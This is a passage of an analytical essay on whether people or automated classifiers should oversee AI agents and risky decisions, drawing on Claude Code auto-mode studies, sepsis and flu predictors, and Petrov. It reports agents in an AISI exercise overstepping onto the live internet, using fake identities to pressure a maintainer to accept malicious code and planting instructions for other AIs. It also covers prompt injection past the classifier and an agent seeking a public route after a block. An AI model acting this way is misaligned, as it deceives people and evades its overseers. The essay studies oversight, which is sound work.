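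Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

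The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
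| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both reviewers allowed it, together they would have caught 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, based on their own catch rate of 13.6%, and chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The commands that got past the classifier probably also looked more ordinary to people. A second reviewer helps most when she notices different things from the first, as in the mixed groups of doctors and AI systems, but these testers mostly noticed the same things as the classifier.

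If a tester's approval could have overridden the classifier's block, as many as 800 of the classifier's 937 catches would have been lost. The true number would probably be smaller, because the testers never saw the classifier's answer and a warning might have made some of them look again. The hospital engineer does see such a warning. The experiment measured how well people review commands on their own, so it doesn't show how often they are right when they override a block.

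### How much of the gap is fatigue

The testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the gap between the testers and the classifier, because testers who had just started already missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Some of the decline in detection may also have occurred because careless testers made up a larger share of those who reached the later prompts. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner than careful ones.

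A more likely cause of the early misses is that the testers expected no danger. Anthropic did not report how often they refused harmless commands, but signal detection theory allows a rough check if we assume they refused 3%, the share of all permission requests that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. A hit rate of 13.6% would then imply a *d′* of about 0.8 and a threshold of about 1.5, meaning that the testers had some ability to recognise danger but needed very strong evidence before refusing. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 65% of dangerous commands and refused about 35% of harmless ones.

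People who expect danger catch about as many threats as the calculation suggests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. The average player caught two thirds of them. The close match is partly luck, since the players, the commands and the time pressure all differed from Anthropic's study.

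The players' vigilance led to false alarms. In 45% of cases, they blocked a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players let through only 12% of blatantly destructive commands, but 65% of players approved a script with a familiar name that sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but those players apparently did not read them closely.

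The classifier is better than a typical person at telling which commands to block, not just stricter. Its catch rate of 89% and false alarm rate of 0.4% come from different commands and possibly different versions, but together they would imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3.9. Even if the true figure is much lower, a typical person could not match it by becoming more suspicious.

### Plans and prompts

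In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since an attentive person would also approve nearly all of a long series of harmless commands. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A user can contribute much more when she reviews a plan than when she reviews the two-hundredth file command of the day. She knows what she wants and which systems other people depend on, and much of that information is unavailable to any classifier. One plan can also cover dozens of commands, so reading it closely takes less of her attention than reviewing each command. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish review after an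 agent has finished, monitoring while it works, and *steering*, which means setting its task, limits and permissions before it starts. They consider all three necessary and argue that designers have to choose where to slow the user down, because slowing her down everywhere overwhelms her.

Users may reject an agent's plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another style of code or changing their minds about the task. A rejection can also be wrong, as when Grigorev turned down his agent's advice to keep his two websites separate. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but nobody has measured whether their rejections make the outcome safer.

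People who engage with an agent's proposals may end up repeating its opinions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with the help of a coding agent. At four points, the analysts chose between two defensible options. The agent made the best honest case it could for one of them, picked by a coin flip the analysts didn't know about. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

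Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But an analyst who adopts the agent's view is a poor check on the agent, even if she has read every word. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own decision before seeing the agent's.

### Harm in real sessions

For its second comparison, in May and June 2026, Anthropic took real work sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

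This evidence is closer to the hospital's situation than an experiment with fake prompts, but it is harder to interpret because nobody assigned users to a mode. The documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so people may use it when more can go wrong. Manual sessions would then contain more harm even if both reviewers were equally good.

The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would produce the same amount of serious harm per session. Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the system more to flag, so it plausibly flags them more often.

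### Objections to replacing the reviewer

Anthropic sells Claude Code and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial interest in these results. But it also published figures that count against the product, including one showing that the first version missed 17% of overreaching actions. A gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to come from small choices in the analysis, and the design of the experiment matters more.

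The testers had nothing of their own at stake. If one approved a command that would have wiped a database, she lost nothing and no customer was affected. An engineer who would have to explain the loss to her hospital has a much stronger reason to read commands carefully. It is unclear how much this stake would help, since users in practice approve 97% of prompts even though they are working on their own projects.

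Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command. The average of 13.6% could therefore mean that everyone had roughly the same small chance of noticing, or equally that about 140 people would notice nearly every time and 900 almost never would. A minority of the bail judges did better than the rule, but this experiment could not have detected such a minority among its testers.

The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier whose rules describe familiar dangers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned,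 none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But similar attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when the company's latest models ran with no reviewer, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

Willison wanted independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within weeks an outside researcher had made a handful of attempts to get attacks past auto mode, and most succeeded. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This would protect the hospital whether the reviewer is a person or a program, because an agent that can't delete live servers doesn't need a reviewer to stop it from doing so.

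Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but the advice still makes sense if they review a single important change more carefully than their fiftieth prompt, which is plausible. Some customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving each step when the agent's work affects other teams. The experiment included no careful reviewers of rare, important changes, so it neither supports nor refutes the advice.

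The experiment also provides no evidence about emotion. The testers were probably bored, whereas the hospital engineer is frightened, which is almost the reverse problem. At 2:45 in the morning, with her manager on the phone, she will not approve the deletion without noticing it. Mild threat did not make people worse at telling cases apart in the electric-shock experiments. Anthropic's results therefore strengthen the first step of the removal argument, that rules predict at least as well as people, but do not affect the second step, about strong emotion.

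### The maintainer who refused

A case from July 2026 is more relevant to emotional pressure because an AI agent tried to apply it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across ten runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

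In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, where volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it describes the margin in several of these cases as narrow and "resting on human vigilance".

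Reuters (2026) found that an outsider had posted the warning. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to work on after more than 20 internship rejections. The agent's account replied to his warning that the change was harmless, and a second fake account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. The replies made him wonder "whether I was wrongly accusing someone," he told Reuters. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

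Demir's doubt resembles the reluctance to accuse that Loconte and colleagues found in people who used a lie detector, and it nearly helped an attacker. An automated reviewer built like Anthropic's would not have had this weakness, because it never receives the arguments for a change. But automated reviewers can be attacked in other ways, and the same agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. A person and a program are unlikely to fall for the same trick, which is a stronger reason to use both than the six extra catches in Anthropic's experiment.

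One success is not enough to estimate how often people catch such attempts, since a malicious change that a maintainer accepts may never be discovered. AISI also stresses how unusual the test conditions were. Still, Demir was in a far better position to review carefully than Anthropic's testers were. He was checking a single change in a project he had chosen, and he had nothing to gain from accepting it. When he became unsure, he had time to get a second opinion. That opinion came from a machine, so this was a success for a person with an automated adviser more than for a person alone.

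### How agents wear down their overseers

Few overseers of AI agents work in such conditions. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight itself causes a similar decline over months.

One reason is that an agent produces plans, commands, explanations and results faster than its user can read them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for each hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

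The other reason is lack of practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to take over. An engineer who has let an agent repair every fault for a year may no longer know the system well enough to tell a duplicate server from a live one, and sleep would not bring back that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

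The evidence for this slower decline is thinner than the evidence for fatigue. It consists of programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether a person catches fewer dangerous commands after a year of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen.

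Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would make the problem worse. Companies often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. A tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and if the company counts her approval as success, training will favour agents that produce more such output. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened. If it does happen, a high approval rate will no longer be evidence that an agent is behaving well.

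On this view, the 13.6% partly reflects approval prompts, and an employer can change how it uses them. Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list work even when the overseer can't notice her own decline. They include compulsory breaks, job rotation, and giving the approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work. The last of these would take the decision away from the engineer who needs the bookings back. An employer can also plant errors as tests and send an overseer on a break when she misses one.

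Planted errors would also supply some of the missing data on individual skill. An engineer who is shown one a week would have a hundred results in about two years, including some from bad nights. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. An engineer who expects that may start refusing harmless requests to protect her score.

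## How statistical rules fail when conditions change

Tests with planted errors measure how well a reviewer, human or automated, catches dangers the testers anticipated. A statistical rule can pass every such test and still fail later when it is applied to cases unlike the ones it was built on, a difference statisticians call *distribution shift*. This is a problem for the argument that emotionally compromised overseers should be removed, because the studies in which rules matched or beat experts mostly used new cases that resembled the old ones. The argument would remove the human in high-stakes emergencies, which are often unusual.

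### Three ways conditions can change

A rule uses facts, *x*, to predict an outcome, *y*. In the hospital's check, *x* might be a server's age and recent traffic, and *y* might be whether deleting the server does harm. P(*x*) is how common each combination of facts is, P(*y*) is how common harm is, and P(*y*|*x*) is how likely harm is given the facts.

Sometimes only the inputs change, so P(*x*) shifts while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. If the hospital takes over a clinic full of ten-year-old servers, a rule fitted to newer machines has to extrapolate. Age and traffic may have the same relation to harm as before, but the rule's estimate of that relation for old servers is based on few examples or none.

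The base rate, P(*y*), can also change while harmful and harmless cases each look the way they used to. Suppose a detector gives an alarm for 90% of dangerous cases and for 5% of harmless ones. If a share *π* of all cases is dangerous, the share of alarms that are right is

0.90*π* / (0.90*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*)).

When 20% of cases are dangerous, the detector raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones per 1,000 cases, so 82% of its alarms are right. When 1% are dangerous, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% are right. The detector still distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones as well as before, but an alarm is now much weaker evidence of danger. The cases it lets through are more likely to be safe, since only about one in 940 is dangerous, compared with one in 39 before.

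The check's two false alarms this week therefore give the engineer some reason to think that dangerous deletions are rare, or that the check is worse than its makers believe. If alarms were independent and 82% of them were right, two in a row would be false about 3% of the time. If 15% were right, that would happen about 72% of the time. But even a 15% chance of danger is a reason to wait if losing the database is 20 times as bad as a delay.

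Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for it by multiplying the rule's odds of danger by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. For example, if the rule gave a case a 50% chance of being dangerous when one case in five was dangerous, the corrected chance is about 4% when only one in a hundred is. Strictly speaking, P(*y*|*x*) has changed here too, but by an amount a person can calculate.

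The hardest change to correct for is a change in the relation between the facts a rule uses and the outcome it predicts. For example, a hospital server with no traffic for a day might almost always be a spare. If the hospital then starts keeping its emergency copy of the bookings on idle servers, a day without traffic becomes a sign of danger. Even simple equal-weight rules fail when the relation reverses like this.

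A rule can also change the conditions it depends on. If the check approves the deletion of any server without traffic for a day, an engineer in a hurry can cut off a server's traffic and wait. Idle servers will then include some still in use, and idleness will no longer be good evidence that a server is safe to delete. An AI agent could learn to do the same if its developer rewarded it for finishing tasks. Even a harmless response to a rule can make the rule look less accurate than it is. If a doctor treats a patient early because of an alarm and prevents the illness, the records will show a false alarm.

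### Two predictors that failed in use

From 2008, Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected these figures from doctors and laboratories, but published them about two weeks late. Google's engineers built the rule by choosing, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 past data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because they are popular in winter. The engineers removed some obvious ones by hand, including searches about high-school basketball. The remaining terms still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and the rule missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which arrived out of season.

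Google revised the rule that year, but it then failed in another way. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and early in 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's. The errors lasted two years, and the rule had worked during earlier flu scares, which casts doubt on the common explanation that alarming news had made healthy people search for flu.

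Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company announced that it had begun suggesting further searches to users, and in February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could make people search for flu more often without being any sicker, so the same number of searches would correspond to less flu than before. This explanation is an inference, because Google never published the search terms the rule used.

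The failure was easy to correct. One week's error predicted the next week's, a sign that the rule was ignoring available information. A projection from the CDC's old figures had an average error about a third smaller than that of Google's flu estimates. Combining the two, and adjusting for Google's recent errors, cut the average error to less than half of Google's. Someone had to keep comparing the rule with real outcomes, which was possible because the outcomes arrived within weeks. Doctors didn't have to replace the rule with their own impressions of the flu season.

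Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis alarm model that gives hospital patients a risk score, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. In an outside test from 2021, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were right.

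Distribution shift explains only part of this gap. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers behind the 2021 test says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Epic and its critics therefore tested the model against different outcomes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' existing suspicions.

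The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When it correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted as though they suspected it.

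Even so, no single threshold worked everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan.

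At these thresholds, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%, partly because sepsis was more common at some hospitals than at others. MetroHealth in Cleveland had false alarms for only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. But sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, so 20% of its alarms were correct, not much better than Michigan's 13%. If sepsis had been as common there as at Michigan, about 39% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

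None of this shows that doctors should ignore the model. A doctor who dismissed every alarm in the 2021 test would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed the alarm for every patient the model correctly identified.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl described a kind of failure that no general statistics on a rule's performance would reveal. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his thigh bone and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the 84%. Psychologists call this a *broken-leg case*, in which a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include justifies overriding it.

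Such facts can't be dismissed just because each one is rare. If there are 50 different decisive facts and each turns up independently in one case in 500, nearly 10% of cases contain at least one. Grove and Meehl accept this point and call it one of the few interesting objections to statistical prediction, but they still argue that experts' overrides tend to be wrong. By the formula for overrides, an expert who was usually right when she disagreed with a rule would outperform it overall, but the studies show that experts generally don't.

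Most of the studies do not quite support this conclusion, because the experts usually had not seen the rule's answer and so were not choosing to override it. Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements probably come from experts weighing the evidence inconsistently or badly, and that these disagreements could hide a smaller number of good overrides.

Suppose an expert disagrees with a rule in 20 cases out of 100. In four of them, she has found a fact the rule doesn't account for, like a broken leg, and she is right in three. In the other 16, she has only weighed the usual facts differently, and she is right in six. If she overrides the rule in all 20 cases, she makes two fewer correct decisions than the rule would, because she is right in nine and the rule in 11. If she overrides it only in the first four, she makes two more. Forbidding all overrides would prevent the loss but also the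 gain. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

People who are free to override a statistical rule tend to find too many broken legs, and Grove and Meehl's analysis suggests why. A hip cast is easy to see, and everyone agrees that a person wearing one will probably stay home that evening. When a parole board makes an exception for a prisoner because he has a new girlfriend, both that fact and its effect on him are much less certain. Almost every case has some unusual feature, so a person looking for an exception will usually find one. She will also remember the exceptions that prevented a mistake better than those that caused one.

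The engineer has a further reason to find an exception, because it would let her end the phone calls. Her best candidate is the server a colleague renamed on Friday. Suppose the change log shows that the inventory still lists the live bookings database under a name that now belongs to an empty duplicate. That fact is easy to verify, and it explains why the check would block a harmless deletion. Her sense that tonight's alarm is like the last two is hard to verify and doesn't explain why the check would be wrong. The log could also show that the machine she takes for a duplicate is the live one.

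### People who did not follow a faulty rule

A technical fault in Pennsylvania created something close to an experiment on whether trained workers notice when a rule is wrong. Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from hundreds of administrative records on the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

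De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Of all the calls labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabelled calls, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls was larger than nine points.

Workers were better still at recognising scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed.

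The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers trained after the score was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who no longer practise.

The workers may never have suspected a fault. Someone who weighs the score alongside the call and the records will depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one, even without noticing a problem. If so, the workers limited the harm because they did not rely completely on the score. The protection was partial, since 57% of the mistaken labels still led to investigations. The study's comparison was with the score the model should have shown, so it does not show that workers outperform a model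 that works correctly. After the model was introduced, a larger share of investigations led to services for the family (21%, up from 18%), so the score seems to have helped overall despite the fault.

The hotline workers had correct records to consult. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had much less information when an alarm went off shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was in command of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that he could not move and felt as though he was "sitting on a hot frying pan". He then telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

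There had been no launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over an air base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, clouds and satellite could line up this way near the autumn equinox. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year. The designers had chosen a viewing angle that normally kept out such light, so they had not prepared for it.

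Petrov doubted the alert because he believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Other operators also told him they had seen nothing. If they were relying on ground radar, this was weak evidence at first, because radar would detect missiles only about 15 minutes before they arrived, roughly half the warning that satellites gave. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed nearly 30 checks so easily. His strongest argument, that a real attack would be larger, relied on knowledge of how states fight wars, which the satellite's software did not contain.

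Petrov's decision shows that a frightened person can be right when a warning system reports a false alarm with high confidence, but not how often this happens. Petrov told the BBC that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50, so even he did not consider his judgment reliable. He also thought that his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would have reported the alarm as genuine. The crew of the Vincennes were also frightened, and they misread evidence that their own computer had recorded correctly.

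The fate of the world did not necessarily depend on Petrov. The BBC calls Soviet retaliation almost certain, but at least three levels of command stood between his post and any decision to launch. Soviet forces were also organised to strike back after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, rather than on a satellite warning alone. If Petrov had confirmed the false alarm, it would have been dangerous, but other people would still have had a chance to recognise the mistake.

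### Whether novelty disables the human too

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives, and then see a white van. People often argue that a human must decide because combat is too varied for any model. Santoro replies by asking why one exhausted person under time pressure should do better in a situation too novel for a model built on extensive data. He concludes that novel situations call for rules that people set beforehand.

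The reply works against anyone who assumes that people are generally good at handling surprises. It works less well when the person is familiar with a situation that the rule was not built to handle. In Allegheny County, the model could not correct the false zeros, but the worker on the telephone was handling an ordinary call about a child. Santoro partly allows for this, since he describes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". He is probably right about such an operator, and the cases of the weaker bail judges and the lie detector users support him. But the worker in Allegheny County had more information than the model, and so would an engineer who could look up the renamed server.

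Santoro also argues that any cue systematic enough to guide a soldier could, in principle, go into a model. Over months, designers can add the cues that recur, and they should. But this doesn't help on the night when only one person knows a decisive fact, and some decisive facts will never recur often enough for a designer to think of them.

The argument for overruling a person is much stronger when the situation is new to that person as well. An engineer facing a fault nobody has seen before has no private information, and her fear may add noise. The rule isn't reliable either, so it is sensible to use a default that was chosen earlier because it does little irreversible damage. For the hospital, that means leaving the servers alone. In war there is no such easy default, because holding fire can also kill people, as it did on the USS Stark.

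A rule's failures can be worse than a person's when many places use the same rule. Hundreds of hospitals used the same sepsis model, so a single change in conditions could cause errors at many of them on the same day. Frightened engineers at different hospitals are less likely to make the same mistake at once.

Santoro would have human operators watch for signs that the system as a whole is drifting and step in when it is, without second-guessing individual decisions. This suits a problem like Google's, which showed up over many weeks, but it would not have helped Petrov, whose system produced one potentially disastrous error in a few minutes.

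### Automated reviewers and changing agents

The programs that review AI agents face all three kinds of shift. Developers release new agents every few months and customers give them new tasks, so the agents' commands change. The share of dangerous commands may rise or fall as the agents improve. A command that was safe can become dangerous when a company moves its data.

Anthropic had Apollo Research test the classifier in Claude Code against unfamiliar attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some attempted to send data outside the organisation, and others involved broader failures or threats to safety. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository was public and whether work was still unsaved.

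Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had kept back. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on attacks that Anthropic had never seen is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix known weaknesses. But the same organisation wrote both sets within the same project, so the second set probably differed less from the first than future attacks will. The main remedy was to give the classifier facts about its surroundings that it had lacked, much as the inventory check lacks the new name of a server.

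Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses. The share of commands that are dangerous differs even more between these tests and ordinary use. Suppose the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands, as it did in the approval experiment, and 0.4% of harmless ones. If one command in 100 is dangerous, about 69% of its blocks are correct, but this falls to about 2% if only one in 10,000 is dangerous. Users would then see about 45 needless blocks for every useful one and learn to distrust the classifier, even though its ability to recognise danger had not changed.

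Agents also look for ways around obstacles. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to evade anyone. But if a developer trains agents in an environment where a reviewer blocks some routes, the training will favour the routes the reviewer misses. The reviewer's old test results will then be a poor guide to how well it performs on the new agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than expected.

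An engineer's dread could influence an automated reviewer even though the reviewer feels none. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages to work out what she has authorised. If she types that patients are arriving, her manager is furious and the servers must go now, the classifier receives signs of her desperation along with her permission. Such language might make a model more willing to approve a deletion, or more cautious. A developer can test this by submitting the same deletion with calm and desperate messages that grant exactly the same permission. If the verdicts differ, her emotions still influence the decision even though her approval is no longer required.

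### What shift detection can warn of

An organisation can monitor a rule for signs of distribution shift. Changes in the inputs are easy to detect because the check doesn't require outcome data. A program can compare this week's servers with the ones the rule was built on and raise an alert if they are much older, or if half of the records suddenly contain zeros. A check of this kind could have caught the fault in Allegheny County, but it would also raise false alarms, because many changes in inputs are harmless.

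A change in the base rate changes how often a rule raises the alarm, but so can a change in the rule's accuracy. The detector that catches 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones raises the alarm in 22% of cases when a fifth of them are dangerous. Suppose the alarm rate falls to 6%. If the detector works as before, only about 1.2% of cases are now dangerous. But the alarm rate would also be 6% if a fifth of cases were still dangerous and the detector now caught only 10% of those, perhaps because agents had learned to avoid it.

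Telling these explanations apart requires known outcomes, and so does noticing a change in P(*y*|*x*) when the inputs look the same. Google could have compared its estimates with the CDC's every week. The hospital has no outcomes for blocked deletions, so it would have to investigate a random sample of past decisions or plant test cases. If it planted 20 dangerous cases and treated 15 or fewer catches as a warning, it would notice a fall in the detector's hit rate from 90% to 70% about three times in four. If the hit rate were still 90%, the test would give a false warning about 4% of the time. But planted cases can only show whether the detector has become worse at catching dangers that somebody has already thought of.

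Monitoring can't detect a broken-leg case, because the decisive fact isn't among the rule's inputs and a single case doesn't show a trend. A warning that conditions have shifted also doesn't settle who should decide. If the engineer gets a message at 2:45 a.m. that tonight's servers look unlike any the check was built on, she has good reason to trust the check less, but no more reason to trust her own judgment until she opens the change log.

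## Who may declare an overseer unfit

Anyone who overrules the engineer because she is frightened has to establish that fear has made her less reliable, as well as monitor whether the rule is still reliable. Her manager, a doctor, a colleague, the engineer herself or the AI agent whose request she is reviewing could make that judgment about her, but several of them would benefit from a particular answer.

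### Reading emotion from faces, voices and bodies

An employer might try to measure an overseer's fear with a machine. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviewed the evidence on faces and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. That is more often than chance, but a camera that looked for scowls would miss most anger. People also scowl when they concentrate, as an engineer reading a log at night might.

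In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues reported that particular facial expressions tend to accompany similar situations around the world, based on six million videos from 144 countries. This suggests that faces carry some information about emotion. But a pattern across millions of videos can be too weak to support a judgment about one person, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

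Bodily signals have a similar weakness. In 2018, Erika Siegel and her colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies and found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or other bodily responses that reliably distinguished one emotion from another. The engineer's heart could be racing because she is afraid or because she has just drunk coffee.

It is often unclear what counts as a correct reading of emotion in a voice or text. Much of the research on voices uses recordings of actors. GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 online comments that Google researchers published in 2020, labels each comment with the emotions that readers saw in it. Language models have improved a lot since then, but one that agreed perfectly with those readers would still measure only how a message comes across.

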